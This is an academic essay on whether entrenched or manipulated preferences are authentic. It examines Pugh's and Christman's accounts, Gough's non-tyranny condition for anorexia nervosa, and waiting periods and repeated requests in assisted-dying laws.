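Jonathan Pugh's 2020 coherence account gives the opposite verdict. Pugh uses "preference" narrowly, to mean a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. Gough (2025) explains in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* that, for Pugh, a person has authorised such a preference when it coheres with her other preferences and with what she accepts as true. She is autonomous when she acts on a desire that an authorised preference supports. Beth meets this condition after the brainwashing, as Ann does, and Pugh accepts that both are autonomous in an important sense.

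Pugh argues for this with a medical example. Suppose that Beth, after the brainwashing, learns that she will be paralysed unless she has brain surgery. The surgery would probably cause a mild cognitive impairment, equivalent to losing five IQ points. Before the brainwashing, she would have accepted that loss to keep her ability to move, but now she cares only about philosophy and refuses. Pugh thinks she can clearly make this decision autonomously. If her doctors operated anyway because they thought the refusal was not really hers, they would be forcing brain surgery on a lucid woman for the sake of values she no longer has.

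This is a strong argument if an authentic preference is one that other people have reason to respect as the person's own. A defender of the historical account can reply that the doctors should respect Beth's refusal because people have a right not to undergo surgery against their will, and that right may protect Beth even if her refusal comes from someone else's values. The reply works less well for decisions that don't involve her body. If Beth used her savings to buy a philosophy library, few people would think her bank should refuse the payment because of what the dean did.

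To explain why people judge Ann and Beth differently, Pugh also borrows Gary Watson's distinction between attributing conduct to someone, as an expression of what she values, and holding her accountable for it. Beth's late evenings express her values, but she may not deserve the same credit for them as Ann. People who notice this may wrongly conclude that Beth is not autonomous.

On this view, what the dean did to Beth is wrong even though her new values are authentic. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends a similar position about blame. He uses a version of the story in which the manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because the attack expresses real ill will, however she came to have it. He still holds that the manipulation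 is a clear moral wrong to Beth.

Cyr takes a position between the two. Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less than Ann would be, because Beth had no control over acquiring the values that led her to do it. Her responsibility can increase as she reflects on those values and reshapes them, as a child's does when she grows up. If authenticity also comes in degrees, an assessor would have a new reason to wait before accepting a preference. The delay would give the person time to make it her own, provided the influencer has stopped visiting.

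The checks fail as a safeguard whichever verdict on Beth we accept. If historical accounts are right, the checks wrongly approve her new values. If Pugh is right, the approval is correct, but the dean, like Ruth's adviser, still gains by being thorough.

### Christman's test

John Christman's test depends on how a person would react to the history of her preference. In his 2009 version, a value or preference is authentic only if she would not be alienated from it after sustained critical reflection, over a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of how it came about. Nothing may distort this reflection.

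The reflection is hypothetical, so a person need not have gone through it. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, which presents an earlier version of the test, explains why the ability to reflect is not enough. Someone who could examine her life but never does, and who would reject some of her traits if she did, is not autonomous when she acts on them. Christman has her consider one trait at a time rather than her whole character at once.

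Unlike the solicitor's test, this one requires the person to consider the trait's history. Christman gives the example of a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her autonomy is in question. The test depends on her attitude to the trait, and her attitude to its history matters only if it affects that. For example, a man may think his upbringing was too strict and still be content with how he turned out.

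Christman requires the description of the history to be adequate, meaning that it agrees with accepted evidence and known causes. This rules out lies but allows a lot of freedom in the wording. The solicitor could tell Ruth that a man from the village came every week to talk through her worries, or that the owner's salesman came every week to train her out of them. Both might fit the evidence, and Ruth might be content with her wish after hearing one and recoil from it after hearing the other.

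This is one reason to require reflection "over a variety of conditions". Ruth's verdict should not depend on her mood, her company or the wording she happens to hear. This requirement is a broader version of the solicitor's check for consistency across framings, since it covers changes of circumstance as well as description. Ruth's reflection must also be sustained and critical, so her acceptance has to last and to survive objections. Christman's test therefore includes all three of the solicitor's checks and applies them to a better-informed question. It can detect an influence that works only while hidden, but an influencer who can entrench a preference can also try to entrench the person's acceptance of how she got it.

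For Christman, a person is alienated from a trait when she has negative feelings about it, wants to be rid of it, and feels it as an external constraint. In the 2009 version, she must also judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Mild regret or ironic acceptance does not count. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, uses a more objective notion, on which people are alienated when what happens to them does not follow from their deep commitments, however they feel about it. A preference could then fail the test without causing any discomfort. This alone would not settle Beth's case, because her present commitments all favour philosophy, though Enoch adds that not every deep commitment counts.

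The test can also reject preferences that seem authentic. In Pugh's example, Alex loathes Ben, who gives a detailed, well-researched speech in favour of a policy Alex has always opposed. The arguments convince Alex, but he feels alienated from his new view because Ben persuaded him. The view still seems to be Alex's own. A rival influencer could exploit this weakness. If Ruth's son hoped to inherit the house, he could describe the adviser's visits accurately but in the most humiliating way, until Ruth disowned a wish she had held for years.

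### An influencer who also instils gratitude

Suppose the dean also has the brainwashers make Beth grateful to whoever made her a serious philosopher. A year later, someone shows her the dean's complete file on the project. She thinks about it for weeks, in good moods and bad. When friends call it an outrage, she replies that the dean rescued her from a shallow life. She knows how she came to love philosophy and is not alienated from it, so only the clause about distorted reflection could exclude her. Pugh raises this kind of case against Christman. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) makes the related point that a brainwashed person may be quite happy with the attitudes she has.

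Influencers can attempt this without special technology. Ruth's adviser could tell her early on that the village pays him, that he means to keep coming until she stops dithering, and that she will thank him one day. If the solicitor later revealed who employs the adviser, Ruth could reply that he never hid it and that nobody else has taken so much trouble over her. A religious or political group can likewise teach new members to be grateful to the people who broke their old habits. Begby's evidential preemption has a similar effect, because it prepares the person for the revelation.

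But gratitude of this kind can also be reasonable. A violinist may be thankful that her teacher made her practise at nine, when she wanted to play outside. The lessons gave her a love of music and the standards by which she now approves of the lessons. An assessor who ignored all approval that an influence had produced would have to ignore hers too.

Christman therefore needs the clause about distortion to exclude Beth's gratitude but not the violinist's. His examples of distorting factors include drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. None of these applies to Beth. He also describes distorting factors more generally as those that guarantee a particular result when people appraise themselves. Implanted gratitude might do that, but so might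 any firm value, since a kind person who reflects on cruelty is bound to reject it.

Suppose Ann is just as grateful to the supervisor who first interested her in philosophy. The two women again match psychologically, so any distorting factor that an assessor finds in Beth's present state of mind is also in Ann's. To say that only Beth's reflection is distorted, the assessor has to point to her past and explain which kinds of past distort reflection. But the test was supposed to identify the troubling pasts by how the person herself would react to them.

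Christman appeals to what we know independently about what distorts reflection. This works for drugs or exhaustion, because researchers can show that they impair concentration on subjects unrelated to the preference. Gratitude need not have any such effect. Pugh objects that we lack this independent knowledge in borderline cases.

An assessor could try to avoid presupposing the answer about Beth by setting aside the attitudes the influence produced and asking whether the person's other attitudes would lead her to accept the result. This is close to Mele's rule about supporting attitudes, and it would be useful with Ruth. The solicitor could ignore Ruth's gratitude to the adviser and consider whether her dislike of the stairs and her wish for company still favour the flat. But music has shaped the violinist since childhood, so few of her attitudes may remain once its influence is set aside.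 The assessor could apply the rule only to influences that bypass a person's judgment, but then the verdict would depend on what caused the preference, and how the person would react to that cause would no longer matter.

Knutzen's theory suggests another standard, in which autonomy requires the capacity to respond to genuine reasons. Reflection would then be distorted if something had weakened that capacity. This standard would help with a version of Ruth who wouldn't care if the service charge doubled. But the assessor would have to decide which reasons are genuine, and many theories of autonomy are designed to avoid such judgments because they allow people to want unwise things. The standard also wouldn't distinguish Beth from Ann, since they respond to the same reasons.

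A moral standard might do better. Adaptive preferences are those people form to fit their limited options, and Enoch argues that a person is less autonomous with respect to such a preference when injustice helped cause it. If this idea were extended to other kinds of influence, it would distinguish the dean, who wronged Beth, from the violin teacher, who presumably did nothing wrong. People can judge the dean's conduct without first deciding whether Beth's values are authentic, so the standard is not circular. But the assessor would have to investigate that conduct before judging the preference, and Beth's own reflection would add little. The standard would also miss changes that nobody caused unjustly, such as new values after a head injury.

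### The regress about upbringing

The violinist's situation is an extreme form of everyone's. Before children are old enough to assess values, parents and neighbours give them both values and the standards they will later use to assess them. If a value is authentic only when the person approves of it by authentic standards, we must also ask whether those standards are authentic, and then whether whatever supports them is, until we reach early childhood and influences that nobody chose. A theory that disqualifies Beth because she did not choose the source of her values seems to disqualify Ann as well. One could accept that social pressure makes many values inauthentic, but Gough thinks this would count far too many attitudes as inauthentic.

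Cyr uses the problem to argue that Beth can be responsible. When people first become responsible for anything, they act from characters that they owe entirely to luck. Cyr sees no relevant difference between them and someone in Beth's position, and anyone who wants to treat her differently has to identify one.

One answer, which Cyr quotes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, is that people can begin to shape themselves before they have a finished self. Even a small child contributes something, and her contribution grows as she does. Beth had spent years refining her values in this way before the brainwashing, but she contributed nothing to her new ones. This distinguishes brainwashing from growing up, but the difference is less clear for slower kinds of influence. Ruth's adviser spread his visits over months and had her do much of the work, including working out her replies and telling her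 family. Her wish grew gradually and with her participation, as a wish of her own would on Feinberg's account.

Mele answers that a historical account only has to exclude certain kinds of history, and need not require people to have chosen their values. He imagines Athena, a being who comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, Mele sees no bar to her values being autonomous, even though she has no past. This approach avoids the regress because it does not require each value to rest on an earlier choice.

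Mele discusses why manipulation should count as a bad history when upbringing does not, using the example of two small boys who are just old enough to be responsible for something. Mickey is a kind child. Mike was a rascal until last night, when manipulators replaced his values with ones like Mickey's, and this morning both boys are kind to a playmate. The philosopher Michael McKenna, writing about a similar pair, argues that it is "just dumb luck" which values such children start with, so how they acquired them makes no difference. Mele replies with the reverse case, in which manipulators give Mickey the rascal's values and he is nasty the next morning. It would seem unfair to blame Mickey, because he had already learned a little from the results of his own behaviour, the new values are very different from his old ones, and he would hardly have been nasty without the manipulators.

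If this is right, manipulation differs from upbringing because it replaces an outlook the person had already begun to form. This explains Beth's case, since she had spent years developing her old values. It doesn't help with people whose upbringing was itself the problem, such as the woman in Evanston's example who was brought up to believe in separate roles for men and women. She had no earlier outlook for her family to replace.

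Christman hopes to stop the regress with the clause about distortion. The self that does the approving does not itself need approval, provided that nothing prevents the person from reflecting normally now. This is plausible for most upbringings, which teach children to question the values they are given. But the clause must also exclude instilled gratitude, and an upbringing can instil gratitude too.

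In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada describes a related disagreement about why manipulated people seem unfree. Incompatibilists, who think free will is impossible if earlier causes determine everything we do, say manipulated people lack ultimate control over their actions. Many compatibilists, who think free will is possible even then, say manipulation has damaged manipulated people's capacities. If damage is the explanation, ordinary upbringing doesn't threaten freedom, because it builds those capacities. But Beth has the same capacities as Ann, so damage cannot explain why her case seems different.

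The solicitor can learn something from Ruth's past without settling any of this. She can start with Ruth's values before the spring and ask what one adviser with a known motive has changed since then. Those earlier values also came from influences Ruth did not choose, but nobody is asking the solicitor to approve those.

But even a short history can be hard to establish. Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman apply Christman's theory to a hypothetical patient who starts gambling after deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. He endorses his new habit, but they suspect that the stimulation produced the endorsement too. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reply that there is very little evidence that the stimulation itself causes such changes. The treatment might have unmasked an existing psychiatric problem, or the patient might be struggling to adjust to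 life without a chronic illness. He might disown the gambling if he learned that the electrodes had caused it, but accept it if it had come from his recovery. His doctors may currently be unable to tell him which is true.

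## Anorexia nervosa and whether a consistent desire can be inauthentic

Ruth and Beth each had an influencer who shaped what they wanted. A preference can also become entrenched without an influencer, and this may happen in some people with anorexia nervosa. People with this mental disorder restrict what they eat to lose weight, often until their lives are in danger. Many patients feel that the disorder is part of who they are and don't want to recover, so psychiatrists call it egosyntonic. *Externalizing your eating disorder* (Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 46 per cent of patients recover fully, a third improve somewhat and 5 per cent die of the disorder.

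Gough uses anorexia nervosa to argue that a desire can fit with everything else a person wants and still not be her own. He claims this only of a significant group of patients, not of all or most of them, and he does not claim to explain what causes the disorder.

### How the desire comes to fit everything else

In the cases Gough has in mind, a young woman decides to lose weight before she is ill. She thinks it over and nobody compels her. The desire then takes up far more of her life than she intended, possibly through habit and the rewards of losing weight. When a belief or another desire conflicts with it, she tends to change that belief or desire instead. In extreme cases she gives up even her desire to live. Gough cites interviews by Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart in which patients said they did not "mind dying" if that was what losing weight required.

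Gough calls this the problem of tyrannical coherence. A test of coherence would miss it. Suppose a student wants to lose weight but also enjoys dinners with her flatmates and hopes to become a nurse. She can resolve the conflict over dinner by eating with her friends and worrying less about her weight, or by deciding that she never much liked the dinners. Most people settle some conflicts one way and some the other. If the student always gives up whatever stands in the way of losing weight, she will also end up with few conflicts. The test would show only how few remain, not which attitude she gave up each time.

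Gough suggests that coherence appeals to philosophers such as Pugh because it is usually evidence that a person's attitudes are interacting well. In these patients, it is instead evidence that one desire has taken over. A review of interview studies, *‘In an otherwise limitless world, I was sure of my limit.’*, similarly describes how people first restricted their eating to gain confidence and relieve anxiety, and how this later became an identity, particularly as the disorder became more entrenched.

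### How the desire does on the three checks

The desire easily passes a check for stability. The 14 patients Voswinkel and colleagues interviewed had had symptoms for about 18 months to 12 years, so asking one of them again after six weeks would tell us almost nothing new.

The desire also survives counter-argument, since patients constantly hear the case against it from doctors and relatives. *First, do no harm*, a commentary on end-of-life decisions in anorexia, notes that patients can often list the risks of refusing treatment without appreciating that these apply to them. In Gough's extreme case, by contrast, the patient may accept that she is likely to die, but she has given up the desire to live that made this an objection. She therefore needs no rehearsed reply and no reason to distrust her doctors.

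None of these researchers tested whether rewording a choice changes patients' answers. But a patient who no longer cares whether she survives has little reason to answer differently when a doctor describes a 10 per cent chance of death as a 90 per cent chance of survival.

The case supports the premise that entrenchment alone does not make a preference authentic. In Beth's story, it is hard to tell whether people object to her new values or to the dean's manipulation. Nobody manipulated Gough's patient in that way, and although she grew up in a society that prizes thinness, so did many people whose wish to lose weight seems to be their own.

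Some philosophers would say the desire is inauthentic because the disorder caused it. Gough replies that the patient had the desire before she was ill. One could answer that wanting to lose weight and wanting to lose weight even if it means dying are different desires, and that the disorder caused the second. Gough thinks a desire usually stays the same as it gets stronger or meets obstacles. He woke up wanting toast, found he had no bread and went out to buy some, and it would be odd to say that he then had a new desire for toast. This example may not settle the matter, since going to the shop did not require him to give up anything he cared about. One could also say that the disorder maintains the desire even if it did not start it. Gough has some sympathy with this, but thinks it explains little until someone says what maintaining a desire consists of.

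Starvation also affects the brain, and that alone may leave some patients unable to reason well about their treatment. Gough accepts this, but his argument requires only that some patients' reasoning is intact, which he calls a very real possibility.

### Fixity, force and inner influence

Gough explains what has gone wrong in these patients in terms of three features of the desire. Fixity means that the desire does not respond as it should to the person's other attitudes. It may come and go, but it persists despite considerations as serious as the risk of death. Direct motivational force makes a desire exhausting to resist, even for someone who disagrees with it. For example, patients who have come to believe they should gain weight still struggle to do so. Inner influence is a desire's power to change the person's other beliefs and desires. Gough compares it to giving up smoking, when a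 craving comes with the thought that one cigarette can't hurt, or that a shorter life with cigarettes would be better anyway.

| Example | Is the desire fixed? | Other feature | Gough's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former smoker will always want cigarettes but can easily decline them | Yes | None | Smoking one would be autonomous |
| A smoker gives in after an exhausting struggle | Yes | Direct motivational force | Not fully autonomous |
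| A smoker's craving reshapes his other beliefs and desires | Yes | Inner influence | Not fully autonomous |
| Someone kicks a dog on a sudden urge | No | Direct motivational force | Not autonomous |

Fixity alone does not make a desire inauthentic, as the former smoker shows, and the person who kicks the dog shows that a desire can be inauthentic without it. Gough thinks that a fixed desire is inauthentic if it is also strong or influential. A strong or influential desire that is not fixed is usually less of a threat because the person can reject it on reflection, though the person who kicked the dog had no time to do so.

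Gough proposes a condition based on these verdicts, which he calls non-tyranny. A person decides autonomously only if she can resist the influence of any given affective state on her decision. By affective states he means desires, emotions, motives and values. She can resist one by changing it or keeping it from affecting what she does. The condition applies to each state separately, so she need not be able to resist them all at once.

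Ruth's solicitor tests for at most one of the three features. If Ruth's wish survives six weeks and several objections, it may be fixed, or Ruth may have good reasons for it. The solicitor does not learn how hard the wish would be to resist or whether it has changed what else Ruth wants. On Gough's account, a preference that passes the solicitor's test because it is fixed meets half of a sufficient condition for being inauthentic.

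Gough thinks Beth differs from his patients because, once the brainwashing is over, her new values interact normally, just as Ann's do. Non-tyranny therefore allows Beth's devotion to philosophy to be autonomous, provided she can resist it. The test looks for something wrong with a person now, and it would not detect every manipulation in her past.

The condition also disqualifies some desires that people admire. A mother who sees her child in danger may be unable to stop herself running to help, and most people find the will to live extremely hard to resist. Gough accepts that such actions are not autonomous, but says this gives nobody a reason to interfere with the mother, whose action probably fits her interests and values. He adds that autonomy is only one part of a good life. But if an irresistible desire can deserve this much respect, showing that a patient's desire is irresistible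 does not settle whether doctors should override it.

### Whether patients regard the wish as their own

Researchers have asked patients about treatment decisions in several small studies. *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (Tan, Hope and colleagues, 2006) draws on interviews with ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) is based on a larger study of 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had the disorder or had recently had it. All 29 thought it right to treat someone against her will to save her life. Many had resisted treatment themselves and were now grateful for it. Several argued that a patient who accepts a high risk of death is usually expressing the disorder rather than her true or settled view.

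A 2011 study in the Hastings Center Report was also based on interviews with 29 women, probably the same interviews. They took place at clinics across the south of England, according to Medical Xpress (2011). The researchers had not asked about authenticity, but almost all of the women brought up the idea of a real self, according to TherapyToronto's *Anorexia nervosa study finds presence of inner conflicts over the ‘real’ self*. Many saw anorexia as separate from that self, and some described a power struggle between the two.

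This evidence supports Gough, but it comes mainly from people who were in treatment. Of the 29 women in the 2010 paper, one had declined inpatient treatment and another had chosen to have none. Few patients who still wholeheartedly refuse treatment will have taken part, and theirs is the authenticity most in dispute. Patients' approval after successful treatment also raises the same problem as Beth's gratitude to the dean, since the treatment may have produced that approval. Many patients are better placed than Beth in one respect, because they can compare the illness with what they valued before it began.

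Treatment can also teach patients to say that the disorder is not really them. Clinicians encourage this, for instance by asking whether a choice comes from the patient or from her eating disorder. All 14 patients interviewed by Voswinkel and colleagues had encountered such language, but they still disagreed about what anorexia was to them. Some saw it as alien, some as their identity, and others as another side of themselves. A few in this last group considered that side authentic. Many had changed their minds during the illness, including one who went from thinking "I am my eating disorder" to thinking "I have an eating disorder".

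If patients identify more with the disorder as it gets worse, they will pass a coherence test more easily the more ill they are. Another interview study, *Your mind doesn’t have room for anything else*, found that the anorexic identity became more prominent as the illness continued and became more severe. Voswinkel and colleagues found no link between patients' views and their weight or the time since diagnosis, but with only 14 participants they could easily have missed one.

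Many of those 14 said that when someone attributed their behaviour to the disorder, they at first sided with the disorder. Later they could often see that the remark might have been right. An assessor who challenges a patient once and notes her answer may therefore record a reaction to the challenge. About half of the patients also said that relatives or staff had wrongly blamed the illness for things they did or wanted. One recalled that her parents did this with whatever they disliked, including things she "genuinely wanted".

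### The case for respecting a refusal

Gough assumes from the start that it would be unacceptable to treat his patients' refusals as legally binding. On Pugh's coherence account, the one desire that fits badly with the rest in a patient at the most advanced stage is any remaining wish to live, and he is inclined to accept that her refusal of treatment should carry legal weight. Because Gough assumes that this is wrong, tyrannical coherence alone does not refute Pugh. Gough's argument against him has to rest on non-tyranny, and on whether an inability to resist a desire undermines autonomy.

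Pugh also considers the view that the patient overvalues weight loss because she cannot reliably recognise what is valuable. Gough objects that an assessor would then be judging her values by their content. The law in England and Wales tries to avoid such judgments. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person has the capacity to make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use it in deciding and communicate her choice. If she can, others must normally respect the decision, however unwise it seems.

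Many patients appear to meet this standard. *The ability to value* says that people with anorexia who refuse food frequently pass standard capacity assessments. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* describes a study by Elzakkers and colleagues in which clinicians judged that 46 of 70 women with anorexia had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The women had been ill for 8.6 years on average. In *The Thin End of the Wedge*, Tarasenko-Struc points out that force-feeding patients who have capacity seems to break the usual rule against treating competent people against their will for their own good.

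Courts have been much less willing to accept refusals. Boyle, whose 2019 article Gough discusses, argues that no court in a recorded case had found that a person with anorexia who refused treatment had capacity. He thinks that patients lose the right to decide because of their diagnosis, which capacity law was meant to prevent. Courts probably see the most severe and disputed cases, so the pattern alone doesn't prove this. Physicians are more divided than the case law suggests. In Takimoto's survey (*Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, 2022), 32 per cent of 85 British physicians who treat eating disorders said that these patients lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions.

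When judges explain their findings, they often describe something close to tyranny. *Problems of Control* (Craigie and Davies, 2019) discusses a case in which the court found that a woman lacked capacity because an "obsessive fear of weight gain" overpowered all her other thoughts. The official code of practice for the Act also suggests that a compulsion not to eat may be too strong for a patient to ignore. Pugh objects that many good reasons are also impossible to ignore. He imagines Sue, who has very mild headaches and learns that an operation for them would probably kill her. She can't ignore that risk, but she is clearly competent to refuse the operation. Gough agrees, and says that Sue could still choose the operation even though she never would.

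Craigie and Davies also argue that courts and clinicians apply this reasoning to anorexia but generally not to alcohol dependence. Gough takes such differences as evidence that vague criteria leave room for prejudice. He accepts Boyle's complaint and hopes a clearer test would make assessors justify each finding.

A more basic objection is that a value can't be attributed to a disorder just because the two occur together. The Prindle Institute compares doing so with the diagnosis of drapetomania, a supposed mental illness of enslaved people who ran away. They risked their lives because they valued freedom, and the diagnosis treated that value as a symptom. Similarly, doctors diagnose anorexia partly because a patient intensely values thinness, so the diagnosis cannot show that the value isn't the patient's own. Non-tyranny avoids this mistake in principle, because it depends on whether the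 person can resist a value, whatever that value is.

### Telling "cannot resist" from "will not resist"

Gough's own veganism shows how hard it is to apply the condition. He cares about animals, never expects to eat meat and refuses to consider it. But he thinks he could easily eat meat if he decided to, and would stop objecting to it if someone proved that animals do not suffer. His other attitudes support his veganism, and he counts it as autonomous because it also remains sensitive to them. At the most advanced stage of anorexia, a patient's other attitudes also support her desire, because she has revised them to fit it. The difference must therefore lie in what each of them could do, and an assessor cannot learn that by checking whether their attitudes agree.

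Asking patients whether they can resist the desire would not help much because, as Gough acknowledges, a patient who wants to avoid treatment has a reason to say that she could eat if she chose. Inferring from her repeated refusal of food that she cannot resist the desire comes close to inferring incapacity from the diagnosis, since refusing food is typical of anorexia. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* lists this circular reasoning among the errors that critics find in capacity assessments. People with these disorders tend to do badly on psychological tests of emotion regulation. Gough regards the results as evidence, but they cannot show whether a particular desire is irresistible.

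The assessor could look for circumstances in which the person would act differently. A prisoner on hunger strike may be willing to die, but if he would eat as soon as the government met his demand, his refusal depends on his reasons. But some convictions have no such condition. A vegan who would rather starve than eat meat might give the same answer to every realistic argument, and so might Gough's patient. To conclude that only the patient is failing to respond, the assessor might have to judge the content of her values, which Gough wants to avoid.

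Changing a person's incentives does not settle the question either. The philosopher Hanna Pickard observes that people with addictions sometimes choose money over drugs, and that many give up drugs as they acquire responsibilities and other sources of enjoyment. She concludes that they could control their behaviour all along and lacked only a sufficient motive. Gough thinks the new motive may give them an ability they did not have before. His father wanted to stop smoking for years but managed it only after having children. Both explanations fit what happened, so a patient who starts eating when her circumstances change may have been unable to do so earlier.

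Better evidence comes from people who try to resist the desire and fail. Craigie and Davies cite interviews by Tan and colleagues in which patients reported great difficulty eating and accepting treatment even when they wanted to. But a patient who has given up every wish that conflicts with losing weight does not try to eat, so she has no failed attempts to report, and the assessor sees only that she does not want to eat. An earlier record could help. If she spent months trying to eat and could not, and only then stopped wanting to, her present agreement with the desire looks more like a result of its power than a reason to respect it.

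## Repeated requests in assisted-dying law

Assisted-dying laws require the person to have capacity, which courts also assess when they decide whether a patient with anorexia may refuse treatment. Many of these laws also check that the person's wish is stable over time by requiring them to ask more than once, usually with a wait in between.

### Four versions of the rule

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act took effect in 1997. Under the *Oregon Revised Statutes*, a patient with less than six months to live must make an oral request, a written request, and a second oral request at least 15 days after the first. At least 48 hours must pass between the written request and the prescription. At the second oral request, the doctor must offer the patient a chance to withdraw the request.

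Since 2020, patients whom the doctor expects to die within the 15-day wait can repeat the request at any time. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) reports that 193 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025 (30 per cent) had this exemption. Oregon Right to Life, which campaigns against the law, puts the 2020 share at 20 per cent. An exempt patient could make both oral requests on the same afternoon, and the second would then add almost nothing to the first. According to Death with Dignity, a group that supports the law, a 2025 attempt to cut the general wait to seven days failed.

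Belgium's euthanasia act of 2002 requires a request to be voluntary, well considered, repeated and free of outside pressure. The doctor must hold several conversations with the patient over a reasonable period, which depends on how the illness is progressing. The act sets a minimum wait of one month after the written request only for patients who are not expected to die soon. For other patients, the doctor decides how much repetition is enough.

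Canada's original 2016 law imposed a ten-day reflection period. In 2021 Parliament removed it for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. Parliament also made people whose death is not foreseeable eligible, but required at least 90 days between the start of their assessment and the assisted death. Assessors can shorten this period if the person is about to lose capacity.

The bill for England and Wales required a "clear, settled and informed wish", as quoted in *UK End of Life Bill* by Nugent (2026), a campaigner who supported it. Two doctors would have assessed the person at least seven days apart. A panel would then have reviewed the case, followed by a 14-day reflection period, or a shorter one for people very close to death. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025. Opponents in the House of Lords then filed more than 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time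 in April 2026 (AP, *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales*, 2026). The Labour MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced it on 17 June (Bone, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*, 2026). MPs rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September (The Straits Times, *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*).

All four texts make voluntariness a separate requirement. The English bill, for instance, required both a settled wish and a decision free of coercion or pressure. So legislators have not assumed that a repeated request is voluntary, although the wait may still reassure doctors and the public more than it should.

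### What a wait can and cannot detect

A waiting period gives people time to reconsider, so it can show that a request came from impulse or passing despair. It can also reveal a misunderstanding, provided someone uses the time to correct it. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a review written for British doctors, describes requests that came more from fear of the future than from present symptoms. One patient feared that doctors would force her to have a feeding tube, and a man with motor neurone disease expected to die choking and in pain. The review concludes that such requests usually disappear once doctors deal with the fears, but it supports this with individual cases. If nobody had explained anything to these two patients during a fifteen-day wait, they might have been just as frightened at the end of it.

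A waiting period screens out more despair when the despair is short-lived. Suppose a bout of despair lasts ten days on average and has the same chance of ending each day, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it outlasts a wait of *t* days is then *e* to the power of −*t*/10. The table uses this formula with invented average durations to show how often a request would still stand after the wait.

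| Source of the request | 7-day wait | 15-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Despair lasting 10 days on average | 50% | 22% | Under 0.1% |
| Despair lasting 60 days on average | 89% | 78% | 22% |
| Constant pressure from a relative | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By the same arithmetic, if patients have 60 days to live on average, 22 per cent will die during a 15-day wait and 78 per cent during a 90-day one. This is a reason to reserve the longest waits for people who are not close to death, as Canada does.

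Only the last row matters for the argument about entrenchment. A man with terminal cancer might have a son who tells him every evening how tired he is and what the carers cost. The man asks his doctor for help to die, and asks again 15 days later. Because the son has been there the whole time, the second request shows only that the pressure has not stopped. Ruth's adviser was also in contact with her throughout her solicitor's six-week wait.

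The man may also feel like a burden even if his son did nothing to make him feel that way. Of the 400 people who died under Oregon's law in 2025, 159 (39.8 per cent) were concerned about being a burden on family, friends or caregivers. This figure does not measure coercion. Most patients had several concerns, and nearly nine in ten were worried about losing autonomy. Someone can love his family, dislike being nursed by them and reasonably give weight to both. But if he feels like a burden because of how others have treated him, the feeling can be just as steady, and asking him again will not reveal its cause.

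### How far such wishes fluctuate

In the best-known study, *Will to live in the terminally ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999), 168 cancer patients in a Winnipeg palliative care unit marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. The median change was under 10 mm for every interval examined, from 12 hours to 30 days. But patients' largest changes averaged 33.1 mm over 12 hours, 48.8 mm over a week and 68.0 mm over 30 days.

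So a typical pair of answers nearly matched, yet many patients had at least one large swing. If a patient asks to die at the bottom of such a swing, he may well be in a different state at a second conversation two weeks later. The maximum figures exaggerate the instability somewhat, since they use the pair of marks that differed most in a long series, which may include careless marks. The main predictors of the will to live were depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general sense of well-being, and their relative importance changed over time.

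Chochinov and Tataryn later sorted the Winnipeg patients by the overall course of their ratings, as Psychiatric News reported in 2002. Julião, Antunes and colleagues did the same in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (2025), for 107 patients in Portugal and Spain who gave ratings once a day for 30 days.

| Course of the will to live | Winnipeg | Portugal and Spain |
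|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 58% | 54% |
| Moderate throughout | 11% | 17% |
| Low throughout | 3% | 4% |
| Falling | 18% | 22% |
| Rising | 10% | 3% |

Only five patients in Winnipeg and four in the Iberian study had a low will to live from start to finish. Another 16 in Winnipeg gained the will to live during their stay. These categories can hide instability, however. Julião and colleagues fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings, so someone whose will to live rose and fell sharply around the same level would still count as steady.

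A person can also have a will to live and a wish to die at the same time. In *I live my own life*, a study of nursing-home residents with an average age of 88, 11 of 117 reported moderate to high levels of both. A patient might therefore rate his will to live quite highly and still keep asking for help to die.

Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel (2000) surveyed 988 terminally ill Americans about assisted dying. According to *Patients’ Perceptions of Physician-Assisted Suicide*, 60.2 per cent supported euthanasia or assisted suicide in a hypothetical case, but only 10.6 per cent were seriously considering it for themselves. A few months later, half of those who had considered it had changed their minds, and about as many others had started to consider it. Patients with depressive symptoms had about five times the odds of starting to consider it, though the confidence interval was wide, from 1.2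 to 23. Few of these people had gone beyond thinking about it, and of the 256 patients who died during the study, only one died by euthanasia or assisted suicide.

People who make a formal request may be more settled, but they also vary. *Death wishes and explicit requests for euthanasia in a palliative care hospital* examined the files of 61 patients who had explicitly asked for euthanasia. Six asked again, and all six had poorly controlled symptoms. Some of the other 55 may have died before asking again or seen no point in it. Still, the six patients' symptoms persisted along with their requests, which is a reason to try better treatment before concluding anything about what a patient really wants.

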